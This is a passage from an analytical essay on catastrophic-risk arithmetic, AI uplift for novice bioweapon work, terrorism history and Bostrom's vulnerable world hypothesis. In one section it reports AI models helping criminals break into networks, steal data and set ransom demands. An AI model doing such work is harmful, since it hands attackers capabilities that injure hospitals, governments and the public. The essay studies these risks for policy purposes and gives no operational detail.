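If the number of capable people rises from a thousand to a million, an attempt goes from very unlikely to almost certain, even if people are no more malevolent than before. A control that stops 95 per cent of attempts would be far more effective than drug enforcement usually is. It would be more than enough for 10,000 capable people, but with a million it would leave a one-in-seven chance of catastrophe.

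The value of *p* is a guess. One in ten million a year comes to three people in a million over 30 years, roughly in line with Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual. Mass shootings in the United States, where guns are easy to get, offer a very rough comparison. The Violence Project, a research centre, has counted about 200 public shootings with at least four deaths since 1966, or around one a year for every 75 million people. Presumably fewer people want to kill millions than want to kill the people in one building, so *p* may well be lower than in the table. If it is one in a hundred million, the chance that at least one of a million capable people makes an attempt in 30 years is 26 per cent.

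Uncertainty about *p* also makes the 95 per cent figure too high. If *p* is equally likely to be two in ten million or practically zero, its average is still one in ten million, but the chance of at least one attempt is only about 50 per cent.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that each causes a catastrophe unless somebody stops it. Real attackers imitate one another, so attempts can come in waves. For the same total number of attempts, more decades would then pass without any, but the authority would sometimes face several at once. Many attempts would also fail even if nobody intervened, which has the same effect in the formula as stopping them. If only one in a hundred unstopped attempts succeeded, a million capable people would create a risk of about 3 per cent over 30 years, even if nobody watched them.

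### Sotos's model

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the same arithmetic to a question from astronomy, which is why nobody has detected another civilisation. In his model *E* entities each have the means to end civilisation, and each uses it with probability *P* a year. An entity may be a person, a group or a state. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is about

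0.7 / (*E* × *P*)

With a million entities and the *p* used in the table, the median is seven years. With a thousand, it is 7,000 years.

Sotos's *P* includes malice, stupidity, mental illness and equipment that fails dangerously. His *E* counts only people who could both make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. He puts the present number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Better defences lower *E* because people whose weapon no longer works are not counted.

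To estimate how far *E* might rise, Sotos counted the author names on scientific papers about genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.6 million, of which nearly 180,000 appeared on at least five papers. If a discovery gave all 180,000 people the means to end civilisation, and *P* were one in ten million, the median survival time would be 39 years. These people have relevant training, but that does not mean they could make a weapon, and Sotos says far fewer are engineering organisms today. Most probably know one part of the work well and would need help with the rest.

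He also argues that governments should plan for risks of disaster well below 50 per cent. The risk reaches 1 per cent in about a seventieth of the time it takes to reach 50 per cent. With 10,000 capable entities and the same *P*, it reaches 1 per cent in ten years, which is short compared with the time it often takes to develop a vaccine.

Sotos assumes that the first use of the weapon ends civilisation, and this assumption matters a lot. In an earlier model by Joshua Cooper (2013), ten billion people had the same one-in-ten-million chance a year of releasing a disease, but each release killed about half the population. Humanity lasted 8,000 years on average before extinction, although ten billion people would begin with about a thousand attacks a year. Presumably humanity lasts so long because a much smaller population contains far fewer attackers and has time to grow back.

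Both models assume that people gain the ability regardless of whether they want to do harm, but someone may acquire it because he wants to use it. Sotos mentions this case, in which *P* for that person is close to one and the size of *E* hardly matters. An authority would then learn more from watching who is trying to acquire the skills than from counting those who already have them.

### How deadly attacks have been

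In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (2013), Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard analysed 13,274 deadly attacks around the world from 1968 to 2007. Most killed only a few people. Among those that killed at least ten, the number of attacks fell fairly regularly as the death toll rose, and attacks with ten times as many deaths were about 25 times as rare. The 2001 attack on New York was unusual but consistent with this pattern. They estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance, depending on the statistical model, of at least one attack that large in those 40 years.

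Attacks that kill ten times as many people are 25 times as rare, so smaller attacks still account for more of the total deaths. If new weapons made the deadlier attacks only five times as rare, the few largest would account for most of the deaths, and people could learn little about the danger from a long run of years without one.

No terrorist attack since 2007 has killed as many people as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Islamic State killed as many as 1,700 Iraqi cadets near Tikrit in June 2014, and attackers led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Both groups had thousands of fighters and controlled territory, and they killed mostly with guns. Terrorists killed about 7,500 people worldwide in 2024, fewer than in the mid-2010s, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace. So far, these figures show no sign that ever smaller groups are causing ever greater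 destruction.

People acting alone have killed far fewer. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and a man in Nice killed 86 with a lorry in 2016. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his airliner, killing the 149 other people on board. He wasn't a terrorist in the usual sense, but he killed more people than Breivik or the Nice attacker because his employer had given him control of a more powerful machine.

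None of this rules out a much deadlier attack. Clauset and Woodard fitted their curve to attacks made with the weapons people had at the time. A contagious disease could keep killing after the attacker had died, which a bomb cannot do, so a pattern based on bombs is weak evidence about how many people an attack with a disease might kill.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, provides the closest thing to a test of what a private group can do with such weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a world war was coming. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and some estimates put its assets near $1 billion. It had recruited science graduates and owned companies that could buy equipment without attracting attention. It spent an estimated $30 million on chemical weapons.

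Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks, which began in 1990, are not known to have killed anybody. Its chemists planned to make nerve agent by the tonne and never came close, but they made enough to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two nerve agent attacks also injured thousands.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011). They found that much of Aum's failure was organisational. Asahara trusted only a small circle with the secret, so the weapons teams could not draw on most of the movement's scientists. An able chemist ran the chemical work, but the man in charge of the biological work lacked experience with the organisms he was trying to use. The strict hierarchy made the programmes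 easy to start and fund, but it distorted how members judged their progress. Brin criticises governments for the same fault, which probably saved lives in Aum's case.

Police pressure also mattered, although the police hesitated to investigate a religious body and Aum kept working after accidents that its neighbours noticed. After a newspaper reported in January 1995 that investigators had found traces of nerve agent near its compound, the group destroyed most of what it had made. It prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid within days.

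It is reassuring that a group with so much money, several years and such lenient policing killed only about 20 people with these weapons, but another group might choose better scientists or have a more patient leader. Danzig and his colleagues compare the danger to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty and some are loaded. One group's failure is weak evidence that others will fail, especially now that a group without the right specialists might ask an AI model instead.

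### Whether AI gives novices the missing skill

Uplift is researchers' term for how much more people can do with AI than without it. The largest study of uplift in a real laboratory is a trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They worked without human help on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

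Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is only weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the low success rates observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. People with AI did get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and users,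 but does not rule out a moderate one.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. They found that the novices were held back by bad advice as well as by a lack of tacit skill, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing laboratory work and cannot easily put into words. On one task, 56 people in the AI group ordered the right materials, but many of them also ordered wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people started the practical stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them, or 41 per cent, succeeded. Fewer people had therefore failed at the bench than the comparison of 12 successes with 56 correct orders suggested.

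That percentage may overstate novices' manual skill, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been more able. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial might well find a larger effect.

Later studies have mostly tested what people can write down. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results for comparison. The study was small, with ten people without a scientific background doing the written and multiple-choice tests and 47 people with a scientific background doing the programming tasks. The models often did better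 alone than with a novice using them, so people who learn to use them properly may gain more.

For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon staff and outside specialists asked people with a little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The study confirmed a material improvement from AI only for radiological attacks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. Those with Beam got lower scores. This suggests that releasing Beam would add little to the danger, but the danger could still be large because the comparison was with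 another capable model. Reflection says that its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

As far as anyone has measured, AI has helped more with planning than with laboratory work, but this could change if machines do more of the laboratory work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe experiments in which AI models directed laboratory robots. They also expect the benefit to depend on the user. A lone novice gets information but still has to do the physical work, while an organised group can divide it among people with different skills. A state gains less in relative terms because it already has experts, though even a small improvement could matter more in its hands.

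### How far tacit skill protects people

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that physical difficulty protects people even if AI helps with some of the work. An attacker has to complete many steps, and failing at any one ruins the plan. If there are seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, an attempt has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding overall. Technical difficulty then gives as much protection as an authority that stops more than 99 attempts in 100. If every attempt faces these odds, the expected three attempts by a million capable people over 30 years produce a 2.3 per cent chance of catastrophe, without any interception.

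This protection is weaker than it looks. If AI makes one of the seven steps certain to succeed and leaves the rest unchanged, the risk over 30 years rises only to 4.6 per cent. But if it raises the chance of success at every step to 80 per cent, the risk rises to 47 per cent. The calculation also assumes only one try at each step, although people in laboratories routinely repeat failed experiments. With up to three independent tries at each step and no help from AI, the chance of completing all seven is 39 per cent.

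Repeated tries help an attacker less if he doesn't know why he failed. As Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out, people can't learn to troubleshoot a failed experiment from a textbook alone. This probably explains why most novices in the Active Site trial did not succeed, even though they could try as often as they liked. But AI models are getting better at this kind of problem. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, expert virologists averaged 22 per cent and the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to the same article.

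Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, and that governments shouldn't rely on inexperience for security. They write for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. They are probably right on the second point, because nobody put this barrier there on purpose and it can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

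### What criminals already do with AI

Computer crime shows more clearly what one person can do with AI, because criminals have already tried it. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. Claude helped the criminal break into the networks, pick out damaging files and set ransom demands, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic judged that such an operation would previously have needed a team.

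In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking individual or small group had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon thought the attackers had limited skill and tended to give up on well-defended targets. The same month the security firm Gambit Security said that an unidentified hacker had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies. Some of those bodies denied being breached.

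Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group working for the Chinese state had used Claude in a hacking campaign against about 30 targets, and that the model had carried out most of it. This is poor evidence about what small groups can do, because a state can hire more hackers if it wants them.

The criminal cases suggest that AI can replace some of a criminal's accomplices, but not that it has raised the maximum harm one person can do. In 2000, a student in the Philippines released the ILOVEYOU virus without AI, and it reached millions of computers and caused damage estimated in the billions of dollars. Nobody knows how many crimes involving AI have gone unnoticed, and AI companies see only what happens on their own services. Most of the criminals in these cases want money and have to negotiate with victims and collect payment, so they have more reason to fear arrest than an attacker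 who wants to die.

### Few people have both the intent and the skill

If AI mainly adds to what unskilled people can do, it matters how many skilled people already want to cause a catastrophe, and there seem to be very few. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, a catastrophic risk researcher, as saying that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy". Those who do rarely have deep biological expertise and the necessary resources. Training takes years, usually in institutions where colleagues might notice that somebody has become dangerous. It can also lead to a good career, which gives people something to lose.

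Some people, however, have both the skill and the intent to carry out a biological attack. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory that worked on defences against such attacks, though he died before any trial and some scientists doubt the evidence. He would not have needed any extra technical help. Chan and colleagues point out that insiders can bypass checks that would stop a stranger, so safeguards on AI models do little to stop them.

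Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI will give people skill without the long training that now accompanies it. Transformer quotes him as fearing that there are many malicious but otherwise average people, and that one of them will eventually kill millions if doing so becomes easy. In the notation above, he expects *N* to grow quickly and *p* to grow too, because the people added to the group will be less carefully selected than biologists are now. If one biologist in a hundred million would attempt an attack each year, but one in a million of those made capable by AI would, biologists' past record would understate the rate of attempts per person by a factor of 100.

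The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a hypothetical future trial in which AI multiplied novices' success in the laboratory by five. They associated that result with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because they thought other obstacles, such as a lack of motive, would remain.

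*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, who have good records on short-term questions, estimated the chance that by 2050 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median specialist put it at 8 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1.5 per cent. If *p* is one in ten million and every attempt works, these figures correspond to about 30,000 and 5,000 capable people respectively. Both groups apparently thought that there would be far fewer than a million capable people, or that most attempts would fail. The forecasts also cover accidents and attacks by states, so the number they imply for private attackers is smaller still. But few of the forecasters could have foreseen how quickly AI would improve.

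### Large groups usually get there first

The economist Matt Clancy has also argued that large groups get new capabilities before small ones do. A new technique is usually expensive and unreliable at first, so only well-funded organisations with specialists can use it. Sequencing the first human genome took an international project more than a decade and cost billions of dollars. Twenty years later, a laboratory could sequence one for under $1,000. If dangerous techniques spread in the same way, governments and companies will understand them, and can prepare, years before a lone attacker can use them. Large organisations also have property and reputations to protect, and contain many people who might report a planned massacre or refuse to take part in it.

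The forum essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI will make experts more dangerous before it does much for novices, so trials with novices may miss the greater and earlier danger. Large organisations have also abused new capabilities. The Soviet Union made smallpox into a weapon, and the Foresight Institute still regards governments as the most able to misuse biology deliberately. If experts and large organisations gain dangerous capabilities first, that is better evidence that lone attackers will come late than that the world will be safe until they do.

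The delay may also be much shorter for AI than it was for genetics. Companies spend enormous sums training powerful models, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result without paying for the training. A delay is also useful only if somebody uses it to prepare. Nielsen notes that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on the world it arrives in, since a pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. If governments use a ten-year delay to prepare vaccines and improve ventilation, the technique may no longer work by the time a lone attacker acquires it.

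## The argument for preventive policing and global governance

Governments can't use a delay to prepare for a technique nobody has foreseen. Bostrom's case for much stronger policing starts from a discovery that surprises everyone and that almost anyone can use immediately.

He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a beneficial technology, a grey one is harmful or a mixed blessing, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. He thinks they have avoided a black ball so far through luck, since they haven't been especially careful.

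### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

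Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, and so spread the secret further. If he and Einstein had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, universities would have closed their physics departments. The physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered what the government was hiding, and some would have worked it out and told their friends or published it in protest. Scientists abroad would have discovered it anyway.

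The government could also have tried to remove the materials, but no modern economy can do without metal. The police could have confiscated window panes and batteries, but broken glass would have lain around for years and some people would have hidden their batteries. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the state may execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, society disintegrates until nobody can make a bomb, and the danger returns when people relearn how to make sheet glass and generators.

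The story requires different laws of physics, so it isn't evidence that a black ball exists. But Szilard could not have known in 1933 how hard a bomb would be to make. Uranium turned out to be difficult to enrich, which protected people before any government had a policy on it.

### The hypothesis

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent every act that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and states also have a wide range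 of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

The word "sufficiently" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If a terrible technology appeared and some modest new law contained it, a defender could call the law a sufficient exit. But Bostrom also says, less formally, that the exit would require policing or governance on a "historically unprecedented" scale, and people can reasonably dispute that.

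He calls a technology a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation. A technology can be harder to use and still meet this definition if a single attack with it is more destructive. He sets the threshold for devastation at the deaths of 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people. Suppose that the residual contains one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, and that each makes at most one attack.

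| Deaths per attack | Successful attacks needed | Share of the residual who must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 120,000 | More than all of them |
| 1 million | 1,200 | 15% |
| 100 million | 12 | 0.15% |
| 1.2 billion | 1 | One person |

A weapon that kills 10,000 people could not reach the threshold through deaths alone, however easy it was to make. One that kills a million could, if it was easy enough for 1,200 people to use it successfully. They would not have to cooperate or even know of one another, which is what makes easy nukes so dangerous. (Attacks on this scale might also wreck the world economy, which is the other way to meet Bostrom's definition, long before deaths reached 1.2 billion.)

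Police would be much less useful against the other dangers Bostrom describes. If a new weapon gave a large advantage to whichever state struck first, a state that could watch all its own citizens would be no safer from its neighbours. If global warming were several times worse than it is, governments could easily see who was burning fuel, but each might refuse to act while others kept burning it. For cases like these, he proposes a global institution that could order every state to dismantle the weapon or cut its emissions. He also considers unintended disasters, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet, which neither police nor a world government would necessarily prevent.

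### Why he rejects milder measures

Bostrom argues for preventive policing by ruling out the alternatives. Giving up technology altogether would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, which he regards as unrealistic and as a catastrophe in itself, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He thinks it makes more sense to give up particular lines of research, and would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. He also wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones, but says this isn't a solution if attack has a permanent advantage over defence.

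Bostrom thinks that changing people's motives would achieve little, because halving the residual, the number of people who want to attack, might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. But that estimate holds only if there are many potential attackers. If few people have the ability and a single success is enough, halving the number who want to attack reduces the risk much more. Reducing the expected number of attempts from 0.3 to 0.15 lowers the chance of at least one from 26 to 14 per cent, whereas reducing it from 30 to 15 barely changes the risk. Bostrom accepts a version of this point for the first few years of a new technology, when perhaps only biologists in a certain type of laboratory can use it. Screening those biologists could reduce the risk noticeably while governments prepare something more lasting.

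Bostrom regards secrecy as a stopgap. If 200 scientists know a secret and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that somebody does is 87 per cent. Some may publish on principle. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb in an article whose author thought secrecy protected the nuclear establishment. Attempts to censor can also attract attention, as Bostrom thinks happened with research on bird flu. He fairly concedes that the public might never hear of a discovery that scientists had successfully kept secret.

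Restricting materials works well for uranium but not for something as common as glass. Deterrence fails against people who will accept any punishment. Extra caution by one laboratory achieves little if a less cautious one can do the same work.

Each of these measures fails on its own against the worst technology he can imagine, but several together might contain a less extreme one. Suppose we expect three attempts, any of which would be catastrophic if it succeeded. Without controls, the risk is 95 per cent. If screening and deterrence halve the number of attempts, controls on materials block 90 per cent of the rest, and vaccines or other defences defeat 80 per cent of those that remain, the expected number of successes is 0.03 and the risk falls to about 3 per cent. This assumes that the measures work independently, and that there is a material to control and a defence to build. With easy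 nukes there is neither, so the authorities would have to catch people while they were preparing.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with a hypothetical system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, which AI interprets in real time. If the software detects something suspicious, such as certain hand movements near certain objects, it sends the recording to a monitoring station. A "freedom officer" there can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors.

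The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's identities until an investigator needs them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In a variant, the system sends an anonymous version of the recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see the original only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. Bostrom says he gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of everything such a system could do.

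He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world economic output. He gives this figure only as a condition, though people sometimes quote it as an estimate of what the system would cost. Monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 at that price would have cost about $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, and less than 1 per cent only after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. The economy has since grown faster than the population, so the total would now be just under 1 per cent of output even at market exchange rates.

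If the whole budget of $140 per person per year went on officers paid $20,000 a year, each officer would have to watch 143 people around the clock, and nothing would be left for cameras or computers. Software would therefore have to dismiss almost everything without human review. Bostrom thinks the system might still save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

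Every country would have to take part in preventive policing, or find some other way to stop attackers almost without fail. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state, even one with an otherwise admirable government, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He therefore thinks Type-1 dangers may require global governance as well as policing. In principle, a dominant superpower able to impose the necessary measures in an emergency would also be enough.

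He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, so he thinks it supports surveillance and world governance only roughly in proportion to its probability. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to conclude that they are small.

### Surprise and common materials

Bostrom argues against waiting until a particular danger appears, because there may not be enough time to act then. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. In the worst case, governments would have hours or days to respond.

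He therefore suggests that a government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government might use the system for repression. Requiring several independent parties to approve its use and giving officials only the information they need could reduce the risk, but he doesn't estimate how likely such safeguards are to work. He also argues that starting the project carefully in calm times might prevent a frightened government from rushing through a worse one after an attack.

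The case for a standing system depends on two things about the technology: how much warning it gives, and whether attackers need anything rare.

| Warning | Attack needs a rare material or machine | Attack uses common things |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Control the material or machine | Build defences, watch people with the relevant skills, and prepare wider surveillance if that looks inadequate |
| Hours or days | Use existing controls on the material or machine | Rely on general surveillance or general defences that already exist |

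Only the bottom right-hand case gives strong support to general surveillance, and even there, defences such as better air filtration might provide some of the protection. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance this century of a technology that would let small groups devastate civilisation, and that a quarter of such technologies would both arrive suddenly and use common materials. Targeted controls might then deal with 15 of the 20 percentage points, leaving five to justify a general system. If that system had a 5 per cent chance of producing a tyranny as bad as the devastation, it would bring no net benefit even if it stopped every attack. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the case for general surveillance depends on other probabilities as well as that of the hypothesis.

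Nuclear weapons need rare materials, and governments had the weapons decades before any private group could have. Nobody can rule out that a future discovery in biology will be different. Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as tracking important biological equipment, checking its buyers, vetting staff and monitoring scientists in certain laboratories. He adds that these would cover only some of the possible dangers, perhaps temporarily, and that a general ability to deal with new ones may require the more drastic changes.

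### Whether destruction is getting easier

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, aircraft or computers, though many people in technology believe they can. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small groups. Sandberg found that weapons had become dramatically more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that the heavier ones needed large support teams. Nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as AK-47 rifles.

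Kelly's claim is more plausible than it sounds. In 2003 a man used flammable liquid to start a fire that killed 192 people on the subway in Daegu, South Korea, more than Breivik or the Germanwings co-pilot killed. Arson is one of the oldest ways of killing people, and an arsonist in a crowded wooden theatre two centuries ago might have killed as many.

The hypothesis does not require a trend, however. If easy nukes had been possible, a graph of the damage one person could do would have been flat until somebody discovered them. But the lack of a trend removes one reason to expect a black ball soon, so people have to rely on their judgement about what scientists will discover. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) gives a reason to expect a break with the past. He argues that superintelligent AI would be dangerous mainly because of the power it would give people, including faster scientific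 discovery that might turn up recipes for ruin. On this view, even an AI that does exactly what its users want could make the world more vulnerable.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", because lawmakers reason badly from unlikely extremes. They would have to weigh an unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent against an unlikely disaster that it would cause, and he thinks such comparisons may be very hard. But ignoring both extremes doesn't avoid the comparison, because doing nothing also favours one of them. Hanson makes a stronger objection to Bostrom's decision to set aside the disadvantages of strong government as already familiar. If future technology creates new reasons for strong government, it may also make strong government dangerous in new ways, and people should look for those dangers just as carefully.

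### A collapse without an attacker

The catastrophic risk researcher David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, describes a danger that police couldn't prevent because nobody would be attacking. A family farm once needed little more than the family, a blacksmith and some draught animals. A modern farm may depend on satellites, specialised computer chips and distant servers, and the farmer may no longer be able to manage without them. If a system needs all of its parts, and part *i* fails with an independent probability *Fᵢ*, the chance that the system fails is

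1 − ∏(1 − *Fᵢ*)

If 50 parts each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 40 per cent. Separate systems can also share a weakness that nobody has noticed. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory. Companies invest too little in resilience because many of the losses from a wider collapse would fall on others.

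Manheim hypothesises that if technology keeps developing in this way, a shock big enough to cause complete collapse will become almost certain. This could happen even if every invention were harmless in isolation. The hypothesis requires that people keep favouring efficiency over robustness in at least one critical system, and keep failing to foresee how things will break. He acknowledges that engineers have designed computer networks to survive failures, so the outcome isn't inevitable for every technology. He presents his hypothesis as an addition to Bostrom's and thinks global governance could help with both. But his hypothesis weakens Bostrom's claim that policing and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, since a world that had stopped every terrorist could still collapse by accident.

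### Who the attackers would be

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, asks how anyone would recognise a dangerous technology and who would want to use it. He thinks the urn metaphor makes invention look more random than it is. Technologies build on one another, so researchers could map which ones lead to which and identify the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares this to taking a broken car to a mechanic, who has a good idea of which parts tend to fail and how they fit together.

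Nobody has seen a black ball, though, so researchers lack the experience a mechanic gains from thousands of broken cars. A detailed map of the risks would also show attackers where to look, and Bostrom notes that research on risks can create such dangers. But even a rough map might help a government choose which materials to control, making targeted measures more useful and general surveillance less necessary.

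Ćirković also argues that the membership of the residual can change. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the residual, so growing surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

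A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Aum's leaders grew up in democratic Japan. But the effect would matter most if surveillance worked badly. A system that stops 99 per cent of attempts would make people less safe only if it caused attempts to increase more than a hundredfold, while one that stops half would do so if attempts more than doubled.

### Whose security it would be

Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry object on political grounds in *Existential security* (2023). They mainly discuss the work of another scholar, Nathan Sears, but they call Bostrom's paper the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritical enthusiasm for security can lead. A threat is usually direct and close, such as an army at the border, and people accept emergency measures until it passes. If governments treat risks as threats, the emergency may never end, because a risk may be distant and uncertain and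 never entirely goes away.

Hobson and Corry also ask who would decide what protecting "humanity" requires. They fear that a global security elite would claim to act for humanity or civilisation while pursuing its own interests, as powerful states have often done.

Ćirković replies that they misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures become more drastic only as the threat grows. This is a fair defence of what Bostrom recommends, since he limits his argument to acts that nearly everyone condemns and does not say surveillance is justified now. But a government would have to judge how large the threat was, possibly from secret information its critics could not check. Bostrom also accepts that the hypothesis alone does not require the means of control to be fully legitimate. On his argument, a superpower imposing surveillance on everyone else could count as a solution, although the people it watched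 would have had no say.

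## Control at physical chokepoints: fissile material and synthetic DNA

A government that controls a rare material has less need to watch everyone who might misuse it. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody has yet made either in a home workshop. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence needs the DNA, and most laboratories order DNA from companies that can refuse to make it. Controlling fissile material is the best-known success of this approach, and screening DNA orders is the main attempt to repeat it in biology.

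### What makes a chokepoint hold

How well a chokepoint works depends on five things. The input has to be scarce, unlike the glass and batteries in Bostrom's story. It should have few suppliers, because each additional one may be careless or corrupt. If each supplier independently has a 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw in its checks, the chance that at least one is flawed is 10 per cent with five suppliers and 98 per cent with 200. Making or moving the input should leave signs that somebody can detect. Few people should want it for innocent purposes, since otherwise the authority has to find a handful of dangerous users among many honest ones. Finally, attackers should need a long time to find a substitute, since otherwise they will just switch to it.

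### Why fissile material is hard to make in secret

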